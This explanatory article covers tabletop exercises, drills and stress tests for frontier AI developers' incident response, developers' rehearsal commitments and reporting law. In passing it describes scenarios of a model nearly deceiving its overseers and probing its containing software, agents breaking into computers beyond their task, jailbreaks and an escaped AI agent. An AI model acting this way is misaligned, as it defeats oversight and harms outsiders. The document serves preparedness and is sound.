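# Tabletop exercises and crisis simulations for AI developers' incident response

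## What a tabletop exercise is and which emergencies it prepares AI developers for

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people respond to an invented emergency, in their own jobs or in assigned roles, without touching any live system. Hospitals, banks, armies and government departments have long used such exercises to find out whether their emergency plans would work and whether the people named in them know they are named. The method also suits frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the governments that would have to work with them in a crisis.

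In one possible exercise at an AI developer, the on-call engineer receives an automatic alert at 2 a.m. An account that normally runs overnight safety tests is copying a large amount of data to a storage location she does not recognise. Transfers this large happen most weeks, and usually a research team has just forgotten to announce one, but these files could include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The engineer can block the account, which would also stop a test run that several colleagues need by morning, call the head of security, or watch for another ten minutes.

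The alert is written on a sheet of paper as part of a tabletop exercise. In reality, it is ten in the morning and the engineer is in a meeting room with the head of security, a lawyer, a press officer and a member of the executive team.

The scenario is the invented course of events, and the sheet of paper is an inject, a new piece of information given to the players to force a decision. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method in computing and cybersecurity, describes injects as pre-scripted messages, such as an e-mail or a news article. Exercise designers deliberately send more injects than the players can comfortably handle, to reproduce the overload of a real emergency. A longer exercise is divided into turns, each with its own briefing and decisions. In this example, the second turn might open at 6 a.m. with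 a phone call from a journalist.

The facilitator presents the scenario, asks the questions and keeps time. Hays and White (2024) explain in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* that in company security exercises the facilitator also controls what the players find out. If an engineer says she would check the last 48 hours of network logs, the facilitator tells her what is in them. If nobody thinks of the logs, the group carries on without them, and the omission becomes one of the exercise's findings.

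An evaluator, who does not play, records decisions, delays and gaps against the objectives of the exercise. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-84, uses the plainer term "data collector". The players hold a short debrief, known as a hotwash, right after the exercise. Their comments and the evaluator's notes go into the after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and what should change. For the 2 a.m. case, the report might record that the engineer and the head of security each thought the other had the authority to block the account, and that the playbook, the plan written in advance that sets out who does what in a given kind of incident, did not specify who had it.

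### From seminar to full-scale exercise

The usual American reference for exercise types is the manual of the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains. The programme is still active: in June 2026 a notice in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) invited comment on its documentation. The manual separates discussion-based exercises, in which people talk, from operations-based ones, in which they act in real time, for example by opening communications or mobilising staff. Applied to an AI developer, its seven types look roughly like this:

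| Exercise | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Speakers present plans, powers and procedures, with little interaction | Whether staff and agencies share a basic picture of the plan | Whether anyone would follow it |
| Workshop | A group drafts something, such as a playbook or a mutual-aid agreement | Where departments disagree about the plan | Whether the plan survives a sequence of events |
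| Tabletop exercise | Players talk through a scenario with a facilitator | Unclear roles, missing authority, conflicting assumptions | Speed, technical skill, whether the tools work |
| Game | Players, often in rival teams, make decisions under set rules and face the consequences | How a decision plays out against an opponent | The same as a tabletop; the result also depends on how realistic the rules are |
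| Drill | Staff carry out one operation, and observers compare the result with a standard | Whether a single procedure works, and how fast | Coordination with anybody else |
| Functional exercise | Managers and their staffs respond in real time, usually without moving actual resources | Command and coordination under time pressure | Whether the people and equipment would arrive and perform |
| Full-scale exercise | Several organisations respond with real staff and equipment | Whether the parts of a response fit together | Any scenario other than the one chosen, since cost keeps such exercises rare |

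For a company, the important distinction is between discussing a response and carrying it out. Grance and colleagues say a tabletop typically lasts two to eight hours and deploys no equipment. They reserve the word "test" for checking a system with quantifiable measures, such as whether staff can complete a call tree (a list on which each person rings the next) within a time limit. A live drill is a test in this sense, because staff carry out a response, such as revoking access keys, on real or copied systems while someone times them.

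Take the 2 a.m. alert again. In the meeting room the players may agree within a minute that the engineer should ring the head of security. They will not learn whether he answers at that hour, whether his deputy's number is current or whether blocking the account actually stops the copy. A live drill would settle all three. It would tell them nothing, however, about whether the lawyer would let the company call the government before it was sure of the facts, or whether the executive would accept a week's delay to a product. Those are matters of judgement and authority, and people can only bring them into the open by arguing about them. Vykopal and colleagues draw the line in much the same place: tabletops train communication, coordination and collaboration, while technical skill needs hands-on practice in an emulated network. (How far a measured quantity such as response capacity would fall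 under a given shock is a separate matter again, for a quantitative stress test.)

People don't always use the terms in the table consistently. Grance and colleagues warn that many people use "test" and "exercise" interchangeably, and that some call any discussion-based exercise a tabletop. A company that reports having "tested" its incident plan may therefore have switched off a server or only held a discussion. Knowing whether anyone operated a system and whether the players' decisions changed what happened next is more informative than knowing the label.

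The two American guides also differ in scope. NIST wrote its guide for single organisations and explicitly excluded large events that involve several. FEMA wrote the HSEEP manual for the "whole community", which includes local and national government, businesses and the public. A developer testing whether its own staff can find and close a leak will get most of what it needs from the NIST guide. The HSEEP manual is more suitable for scenarios that require a call to a ministry, a cloud provider or a rival developer.

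### From war games to AI emergencies

Tabletop exercises began in armies. In the 1820s the Prussian army took up *Kriegsspiel*, a map game in which two sides gave written orders to an umpire, who told each side only what its own troops could have seen. The facilitator and injects in today's exercises descend from this arrangement. The US Naval War College made gaming part of its teaching from the 1880s. In the 1950s the method moved from commanders to governments. The research organisation RAND ran political crisis games in which specialists played the part of states, and American civil-defence authorities held a yearly exercise, Operation Alert, to rehearse for a nuclear attack on the country's cities.

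Public health and computer security later adopted the method. In Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in June 2001, former senior officials played the US National Security Council during a fictional smallpox attack. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016. Vykopal and colleagues report that two large cybersecurity series have run since 2010: Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn organises, and Cyber Europe, which the European Union's cybersecurity agency runs. Both mix the exercise types, with some teams working in an emulated network while others handle decisions, procedures and communication with partners abroad. Grance and colleagues noted in 2006 that NIST's security controls already required US federal agencies to exercise or test their contingency and incident-response plans at least once a year. RAND and the US cybersecurity agency CISA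 have since applied the format to AI.

Proposals that governments should prepare for AI emergencies as they do for terrorism or pandemics date from the same period. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three scenarios from the standpoint of the US federal government: a developer loses control of a system that is speeding up its own research, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, and users strip the safeguards from a published model and use it for biological weapons. For each scenario, they asked how the government would find out, what it could do, and where it would fail.

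The paper sorts the failures into three stages. Detection fails when the government does not hear of the danger in time. Escalation fails when an official hears of it but does not know whom to tell, or tells a superior who lacks the background to see why a model that is good at AI research is a security matter. Response fails when the right people know but have no plan. The paper's ten recommendations include regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such reports, auditors placed inside the companies, an emergency preparedness office, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills to check that escalation and response work in practice. The paper describes tabletop exercises as one way to clarify what each agency is, and is not, expected to do.

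Part of the paper is out of date because it relied on the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Nobody played out the scenarios, so the gaps it identifies are based on reasoning about how officials would behave, rather than observation. The scenarios rest on five assumptions about AI progress, including that capabilities may advance faster than the techniques for controlling them. Wasil and colleagues claim only that these assumptions are plausible enough to prepare for, and they concede that their AI takeover scenario, taken by itself, is quite unlikely. The division into detection, escalation and response does not depend on that scenario and applies equally to the engineer at 2 a.m., who has detected something but is stuck at escalation.

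### The emergencies at issue

Four kinds of emergency concern a frontier developer in particular.

Tabletop exercises can prepare developers for the theft of model weights. In a scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a responsible developer plans to pause work on a powerful model until its safeguards are ready. A foreign state then obtains the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work without safeguards, which defeats the purpose of the pause.

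**A dangerous capability found in testing.** Nothing has happened outside the company yet, and people may reasonably disagree about whether there is an emergency. In the 2024 paper's first scenario, tests suggest that a model can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it and can find new flaws in the software that contains it. The safety team asks for a slower pace, but the leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful competitor would get there first. Such a company has to rehearse making a decision under commercial pressure and with incomplete evidence. Ideally, the rehearsal includes an escalation threshold, which is a condition agreed in advance that moves the matter to a higher level of authority.

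**Misuse of a released model.** Users bypass the safeguards and use the model to work on, say, a cyberattack or a pathogen. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can make a deployment correction, which means changing the model or access to it. Corrections range from limiting some users to withdrawing the model entirely. The developer can't do this if it has published the weights. In the 2024 scenario, a cheap way to defeat the safeguards appears within a few months of the weights being published.

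**Agents acting outside their permitted scope.** An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. A developer's agent may break into a computer that its task doesn't cover, as agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. This can happen without an outside attacker, and the first people to notice may work for the company whose computer was broken into.

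One emergency can lead to another, since a thief who has the weights can misuse them at any time. Most developers will already have a plan for an ordinary data breach, but that plan is poorly suited to covering all four emergencies.

The first difficulty is that a copied model cannot be recalled. Stolen customer records cannot be recalled either, but a company can make them less useful by resetting passwords or asking banks to reissue cards, whereas stolen weights work as well for the thief as they did for the developer. Wasil and colleagues write that weights cannot be "unreleased", so they would put most of the effort into prevention, for both theft and open release. An exercise that opens the morning after the theft will mostly rehearse notification and public statements, because the decisions that could have kept the weights inside the company had to be made in the minutes or hours while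 the copying was still under way.

The harm may also fall on people who have no connection with the company. A developer can write to the customers affected by a data breach because it has a list of them, but it has no such list of the people who catch a disease that someone made with a model's help, or of the hospitals that a cyberattack shuts down. The people able to limit the damage work in public health, law enforcement and network defence, and a developer's incident plan may not include a telephone number for any of them. Because some of the harm from each day of delay falls on others, the developer's estimate of how long it can investigate before telling anyone deserves some suspicion.

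Finally, the developer may hold most of the evidence, including the test results, the usage logs and the model itself. Wasil and colleagues point out that researchers at the companies are often the first to see a warning sign, and that the government could have missed it even under the 2023 order. The order required developers to share the results of safety tests, but not to report a worrying capability that a researcher noticed during development, outside any formal test. In the paper's first scenario, some employees are alarmed and would talk to the government, but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Under the paper's plan for the first 48 hours after detection, the government would halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring AI and national-security experts together. The government would need the developer's staff for the first two steps,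 and the experts would need the developer's records.

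## What developers have promised to rehearse and what is known of their practice

The clearest public promise by a frontier developer to rehearse emergencies appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the heading "Readiness", Anthropic promised to write internal safety procedures for incidents and gave three examples: pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and severe jailbreaks (requests worded so that a model ignores its safeguards) or vulnerabilities in released models. It then added one sentence on practice: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

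The examples cover theft, misuse, and a dangerous capability found in testing. They don't include an agent acting outside its permitted scope, though the company was free to rehearse that too.

Anthropic was less specific about the exercises than about other commitments in the same document. It tied its full capability assessments to a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of training effort) or six months of accumulated improvements, and it planned to re-approve its safeguards at least once a year. It gave no interval, format or list of participants for the exercises, and it did not say who would see the results. Either a two-hour conversation among managers or a timed live drill in which engineers cut off access to the weights would have kept the promise.

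### What happened to Anthropic's promise in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no section on readiness, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains neither the incident scenarios nor the promise to run exercises. Several of the promises that accompanied it remain, including the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance and a roughly yearly review by a third party. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, but its entries for that version and the four revisions since do not mention the exercises.

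Anthropic may still hold exercises even though it dropped the sentence from its policy, and the commitment may have moved to another document. Anthropic explains in version 3.4 that it wants to limit the policy to its most central measures and cover legal requirements in separate documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to comply with a new California law. According to Anthropic, the framework covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, but the announcement does not mention exercises.

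The rewrite also changed what an exercise about pausing would have to rehearse. Under version 2.2, if a model in training matched one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was in place. Under version 3.4, its commitment to delay its most capable models depends on its competitors. For example, it will delay if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It may also pause in other circumstances. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for a promised delay are met.

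In 2025 a facilitator could have given the players a test result and watched whether they stopped the training run. Now the players would also need information about rival companies, and they would probably spend much of the session arguing over how reliable the information was. If anything, that makes the exercise more useful, since the same argument could take days in a real case.

Anthropic has also described preparations that come closer to live drills. Its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024, which the company explicitly calls non-binding. It intended to have outside specialists simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through the software supply chain. It also planned to respond rapidly to jailbreaks. Staff would patch the weakness or, if no patch was ready, change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits,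 and would pass difficult cases to human reviewers. A simulated attack mainly tests the defences. For it to test the response as well, either the defenders must not know that the attack is simulated, or someone must follow the alarm up to the people who would have to decide.

### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI had made a similar promise earlier, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023). It planned "safety drills", recommended at least once a year, so that staff could practise their default responses to fast-moving emergencies. The plan also covered the pressure that the company's own business and culture might put on those responses, which few emergency plans consider. OpenAI left the drills out of version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025.

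OpenAI has since reported that it had formal incident response plans, including protocols specific to AI safety. The report appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of developers. OpenAI listed escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across several departments. A company can have all of these and still not know whether its response lead and its lawyers would agree during an incident about who may take a model offline. OpenAI added that it had worked "lessons learned" into the plans, which could have come from exercises or from real incidents.

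Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI appear to have made no public promise to exercise an incident plan for their most capable models. The Future of Life Institute found no information even about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company does plan to respond to dangerous capabilities. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company writes a response plan, which applies measures chosen in advance and may include pausing deployment or development. Staff cannot rehearse the plan before it is written, but they could practise writing one with a deadline and incomplete test results.

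xAI published a list of steps in 2025 for an imminent threat of serious harm, including calling law enforcement, revoking the access of the users involved and temporarily shutting the system down. These are decisions that a tabletop exercise could test quite easily, but the company did not undertake to hold one. Meta's framework of the same year does refer to regular exercises, in which experts imagine how somebody could misuse a model. Their purpose is to identify threats. Nobody in them practises what the company would do once a threat had materialised.

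In June 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia joined US federal officials and security companies in the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The American cybersecurity agency CISA later published a playbook that drew on exercises of this kind. Participation shows that a company sent people to a session about co-operation, but it is weak evidence that the company has practised its internal decisions, which it would probably not want to discuss in front of competitors.

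These six companies are only half of the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by the time METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Rehearsing the reaction or the containment

In a rare account of what executives at these companies are preparing for, Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They expected a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut off banking, internet connections or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they thought a major event would come within six to twelve months.

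The scenarios in the report mostly concern politics. The planners assume that the Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and move quickly against AI, and that Congress may lack the knowledge to handle the issue. According to Curi, the planners look for worst cases but focus mainly on informing members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

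OpenAI confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told Curi that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and added that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The description fits a tabletop exercise. OpenAI did not say which teams take part, how often they meet or what the scenarios are, so its exercises may well include containment. Anthropic declined to comment. The article's account of the political planning relies largely on unnamed sources and does not necessarily cover everything the companies rehearse.

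Still, a company may do very well in an exercise about the public reaction to an incident and remain unable to stop the harm. Containment means stopping or limiting that harm by blocking accounts, isolating a system, restricting or withdrawing a model, or warning the people whose networks are under attack. It takes place over minutes and hours, and engineers, security staff and whoever can authorise an expensive shutdown have to practise it. An exercise about the public reaction can start its scenario the morning after the incident, and its players are executives, lawyers, press officers and lobbyists.

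A case in the same article shows how much the two can differ. The security firm CrowdStrike alleges that a hacker from China used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, then asked Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. In an exercise built on this case, the players in a reaction session would work out what to tell journalists about Claude's part in the crime. In a containment session, they would have to find the account, decide whether to block it at once or watch it for evidence, and get the logs to the banks and the Korean police. They would also discover that blocking the account would not affect copies of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and run.

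A company has more reason to rehearse for the public and political reaction than for containment, because lost trust and hostile laws would hurt it directly, while part of the harm from slow containment falls on outsiders. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask about containment specifically. The two tasks can also affect each other. A press officer who denies too early that a model was involved can mislead the defenders as well as the public, and an engineer who wipes a compromised machine may destroy evidence the company needs to answer a minister's questions. A better exercise would probably start with the technical alarm and bring in the journalists while the engineers are still working.

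### What the law requires

American and European rules for frontier developers mostly require them to have plans for incidents and to report incidents. These duties are easily confused with a third, which is to practise the plan.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, developers must also report such incidents to the state within 15 days and face fines for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law does not require developers to hold exercises.

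The California law could still make a voluntary promise binding. A developer whose framework promised a yearly exercise on the theft of weights would risk a penalty for skipping it. The readiness sentence in Anthropic's old policy carried no such risk under this law. California could enforce that promise if Anthropic has moved it into its compliance framework, but not if the company has dropped it.

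New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on written frameworks and reports rather than rehearsals. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance, adds deadlines that depend on the harm. For example, providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights. The Code also touches on preparation, and METR's (2025) example of a company framework, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, includes a section titled "Serious incident response readiness". A developer could fill that section with named staff and a procedure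 rather than a schedule of exercises, which the Code does not appear to require. Meta declined to sign the Code, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

The deadlines give a company a practical reason to rehearse, because the definition of a reportable incident varies by jurisdiction. In California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, while in Europe it can trigger a five-day deadline even if nobody is hurt. Rehearsing lets the company's lawyers work this out before a real theft, so they don't use up part of the five days on it.

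China's guidance for generative AI services comes closer to requiring exercises than any American or European rules for AI. Under the country's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, every network operator must have an emergency plan for security incidents, but only operators of critical information infrastructure must also hold regular drills. For generative AI services, the national cybersecurity standards committee has issued guidance on emergency response that treats drills as part of the preparation. The guidance is not legally binding, and a provider could presumably satisfy it with a drill about harmful content that would teach it little about handling stolen weights.

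### How an outsider could check

A company that wants credit for an exercise could publish its date, the type of scenario, the seniority of the players, the name of any outside evaluator and whether anyone operated a real system. It could later report how many problems were found and how many were fixed. None of this would help an attacker much. But readers would still have to take the company's word for it, and a company could publish all these details about an exercise with an undemanding scenario.

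An independent reviewer could learn more by asking for the injects, the attendance list and the evaluator's notes, and by comparing the playbook before and after the exercise. Another quick test is to ask an on-call engineer who missed the exercise which staff are allowed to block an account that is copying weights. If the engineer does not know, the lessons have not reached everyone who needs them. Partners such as a cloud provider or a ministry can also confirm whether anyone from the developer called them during the exercise.

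Anthropic already pays for a third-party review that could have confirmed that exercises took place, though hardly that they went well. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the reviewer was to check about once a year whether the company had kept its main procedural commitments, focusing on procedure rather than outcomes. The review continues under version 3.4, but that policy no longer includes exercises for the reviewer to check.

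Anthropic could also describe a yearly exercise in its Risk Report, which it now undertakes to publish every three to six months. When the company describes a safeguard there as being in place, it commits to keeping its practice in line with the description or reporting noteworthy departures. The same commitment would then cover the exercise.

Developers have a fair argument against publishing the full results of an exercise, because an after-action report lists weaknesses and some will not have been fixed yet. Anthropic's Risk Reports raise the same problem, so Anthropic publishes a redacted version, discloses that each redaction exists, and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. A developer could do the same with an after-action report, or delay publishing it until staff had fixed the weaknesses.

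No frontier developer appears to have published an after-action report from an exercise of its own incident plan, even a redacted one. OpenAI has confirmed that it holds exercises but has not released any results. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to hold exercises, but it has published no findings from any.

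## Choosing between a tabletop exercise, a live drill and a quantitative stress test

The term "stress test" can be vague, but in banking it means a calculation of how much capital a bank would have left after a specified shock. AI developers can borrow the method, but they would learn different things from it than from a tabletop exercise.

### How a bank stress test works

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large American banks against a hypothetical recession. For the 2026 test, it assumed that unemployment would peak at 10%, house prices would fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

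A set of models then estimates each bank's income and losses under this shock. According to the Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026), the models use the scenario and the banks' own data on their finances and risks. They estimate, for example, how much of each type of loan borrowers would fail to repay. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projects losses of 17.1% on credit cards but only 1.5% on ordinary American mortgages, so a bank that lends mainly on cards would lose a far larger share of its loans than a mortgage lender in the same recession.

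The output is a ratio:

post-stress capital ratio = (capital + income − losses) / risk-weighted assets

Capital is roughly the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily.

The 32 banks in the 2026 test started with about $1,611 billion of capital, or 12.8% of their $12,584 billion in risk-weighted assets. Over the scenario's nine quarters, the models projected $719 billion of income and $718 billion of losses and provisions for losses, with risk-weighted assets ending at $12,541 billion. The formula gives (1,611 + 719 − 718) / 12,541, or about 12.9%. The Fed's figure is 12.7% because the full calculation includes items the short formula omits, such as taxes, dividends and changes in the value of securities.

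The ratio fell to 11.2% before it recovered. The Fed compares this low point with the mandatory minimum, which American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* gives as 4.5%. Every bank passed, and First Citizens came closest to the minimum, with a low of 6.7%.

These figures look more exact than they are. In the 2025 test, the combined ratio of 22 banks fell by 1.8 percentage points, less than in other recent years. The Fed attributed part of the smaller decline to unintended volatility in its models, according to RegReport's *Feds 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025).

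### Working backwards from a failure

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and looks for conditions that would cause it. The European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes such a test of 110 banks in 2026. The ECB told each bank to assume that its capital ratio had fallen by 3 percentage points and to design a geopolitical scenario that would cause the fall. The ECB chose 3 points as a conservative figure. Over the past two decades, in years when an EU banking sector lost capital, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

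The banks proposed wars, energy shortages, sanctions and cyberattacks, and about a quarter proposed a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Some needed much larger economic shocks than others to reach the target. A bank that needs an implausibly large shock may be safe, or its model may respond too weakly to shocks, which would concern the ECB.

*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes approaches to reverse stress testing that range from narrative analysis to fully model-based methods. The narrative kind is close to a tabletop exercise in which the players start from a disaster and reason back to its causes. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that some groups in RAND's exercises on advanced AI similarly went back to the time before the crisis and discussed what could have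 prevented it.

### How the tabletop exercise differs

| | Quantitative stress test | Tabletop exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A shock expressed in numbers, with data on the company's current position | A story told through injects, with the players' knowledge of their own jobs |
| What produces the result | Equations | People's decisions and the facilitator's replies |
| Output | A quantity, such as a capital ratio or a backlog | A record of decisions, delays, disagreements and gaps |
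| Repeatability | The same model and inputs give the same answer | Different players, or the same players a month later, may decide differently |
| What counts as failing | The quantity crosses a limit | The players miss an objective, in the judgement of the evaluators |

A second tabletop exercise doesn't repeat the first as exactly as a second calculation would, even with the same scenario. RAND ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government officials. The team also made small changes to the scenario between runs. *Wargame Handbuch*, a German guide to war games, lists differing outcomes among the method's limitations.

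The last row of the table matters most to a manager who wants to report a result. A bank with a capital ratio of 4.4% is below the minimum regardless of what anyone thinks of its management, but players who took 50 minutes to block an account have failed only if someone set a shorter limit, such as 30 minutes, beforehand.

### Whether games count as evidence

Smith and colleagues, drawing on Edward Parson's 1996 essay *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, argue that games help researchers explore the relationships within a policy problem when those relationships are unknown, or when nobody fully understands which factors matter.

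To write the equations for a quantitative stress test, an analyst must already know which quantities affect which others. The Fed can link unemployment to credit-card losses because it has records of both from earlier recessions. Nobody has such records for AI agents that spread through other people's networks, so an analyst would have to guess at the equations. Experienced players, however, may bring up a factor that the analyst had not considered. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players' preferred response to a huge cyberattack depended on who they thought was behind it. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it, but if an AI agent had escaped control, they needed China's help to contain it. An analyst could have modelled the power cuts in great detail and still left out who caused them.

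The Western Approaches Tactical Unit is a good wartime precedent. It used a series of war games to work out the tactics of German U-boats, and it trained 5,000 escort commanders (Mouat, 2025, *Manual Wargaming*). The Royal Navy knew which ships it had lost but not exactly how the submarines were reaching them. The unit's staff replayed the attacks and arrived at an explanation, which the escorts could then test at sea.

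A drawback of games is that they produce neither probabilities nor estimates of loss. In Robot Insurgency, 26 people die in Los Angeles because the designers wrote that into the scenario. However many times RAND runs it, a government cannot learn from the results how likely such an attack is or how many people would die in a real one. An executive dividing a budget between more reviewers and better protection for model weights needs such estimates. Without them, a vivid exercise may lead the executive to spend money on whichever emergency the designers happened to choose.

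Military specialists largely accept that war games should not be relied on for prediction. The French armed forces' *Wargaming Handbook* (CICDE, 2024) presents them as a tool for analysing players' actions and their consequences, mostly in qualitative terms, and rules out prediction as a purpose. *Professional wargaming* (Curry, 2020) cites errors in past games as a reason not to trust their predictive power too much. Some errors are hard to avoid because the facilitator has to decide what happens after a player acts. If a player shuts down a data centre, for example, the facilitator's answer may be no better founded than the assumptions in a bad model.

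However, this objection is weaker than it seems, because a bank stress test doesn't estimate the probability of the shock either. The Fed calculates what a severe recession would do to the banks. A stress test adds an estimate of the loss if the shock occurs, and that estimate is useful only if the analyst understands how the shock causes the loss.

Some findings are useful without an estimate of probability. In the 2 a.m. example, one session is enough to reveal the confusion over who could block the account, and the company should fix it whether or not a theft is likely. A tabletop exercise is good evidence of such gaps, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing theft. Mouat recommends using the methods in sequence: qualitative games to understand a problem, analysis to measure it, a real-life test of the solution, and training games for practice.

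### One backlog examined in four ways

In a hypothetical case, a developer's monitoring software raises 500 alerts a day about possible misuse of its model. Ten reviewers read them, and the company rates each at 60 alerts a day. The team can therefore handle 600 alerts a day, which is 100 more than it normally receives.

For a quantitative stress test, an analyst assumes that alerts rise fivefold for three days, perhaps because a way around the model's safeguards is spreading online. The model is a single line:

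daily growth of the backlog = (500 × surge) − (number of reviewers × alerts per reviewer)

In a fivefold surge, 2,500 alerts arrive each day and the team can review 600, so the backlog grows by 1,900 a day and reaches 5,700 after three days. If the team reviews alerts in order, one that arrives at the end of the third day waits nine and a half days, which is far too long if the user is asking about a pathogen. After the surge, the backlog shrinks by only 100 alerts a day and takes 57 days to clear. The company would have needed 42 reviewers to keep up during the surge.

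The choice of a fivefold surge was a guess, so the analyst also does a reverse stress test. The company decides that it has failed if the backlog after three days is larger than the team can review in one day, which is 600 alerts. The limit is the surge s at which

3 × (500s − 600) = 600

and the solution is s = 1.6. The team can cope with 800 alerts a day for three days, but not with more. The analyst could have found this limit by trying one surge after another in the first calculation, but people who are imagining a crisis tend not to try such small numbers. A successful product launch might bring in 60% more alerts without any attacker being involved.

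In both calculations the analyst assumed, without testing it, that each reviewer could handle 60 alerts a day. The company now holds a live drill in which the ten reviewers work through a day's worth of realistic alerts, and they manage 40 each. The figure of 60 came from ordinary days, when reviewers close many alerts at a glance. In the drill they follow the written procedure, which requires them to read the whole conversation and get a second opinion on doubtful cases. At that pace the team handles 400 alerts a day, and the backlog grows by 100 even on a normal day.

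The new figure also changes the earlier results. A fivefold surge now adds 2,100 alerts a day, and the limit in the reverse stress test falls from 1.6 to about 1.07, so a rise of 7% over three days would cause a failure. The company must either hire reviewers or shorten the procedure, a need it had no reason to suspect before the drill.

Finally, the company holds a tabletop exercise on the fivefold surge. In the facilitator's inject, 2,000 of the 2,500 daily alerts come from a single large customer that resells model access to its own users. Suspending this customer would immediately bring daily alerts back to 500. The participants disagree about how to proceed, and none of them knows who is right. The head of the review team believes she has the authority to suspend any account, the sales director believes suspending a contract of this size needs the chief executive's approval, and the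 lawyer wants to give the customer notice first.

Neither the equation nor the drill could have revealed this, because the equation has no term for authority and the reviewers in the drill only had to read alerts. On the company's original figures, being able to suspend the customer promptly would help about as much as hiring 32 reviewers. But the tabletop exercise would not have exposed the wrong rating, because the players would have told the facilitator in good faith that the team could handle 600 alerts a day.

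The order of the methods matters here too. The company did its calculations first because they required few resources, then had to redo them. A short drill beforehand would have given the analyst a reliable figure to use.

### How financial supervisors combine the methods

Supervisors of banks and insurers often mix calculation, discussion and live testing, and they use the term "stress test" for some of the mixtures.

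The ECB (2024) ran a cyber resilience stress test from January to July 2024 that had little in common with the Fed's calculation. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and a cyberattack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents on how they would respond. The ECB also chose 28 of them to actually recover their IT systems, provide evidence that the recovery had worked and host a visit from supervisors.

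The ECB concluded that the banks had response and recovery plans but still had room to improve. It told them to make sure they could meet their own recovery targets, to assess how much they depended on outside technology suppliers and to adequately estimate their losses from an attack. It gave the banks individual feedback and did not use the results to set capital guidance. Supervisors had evidence that staff could restore a system at about a quarter of the banks, but had only the banks' answers and documents for the rest.

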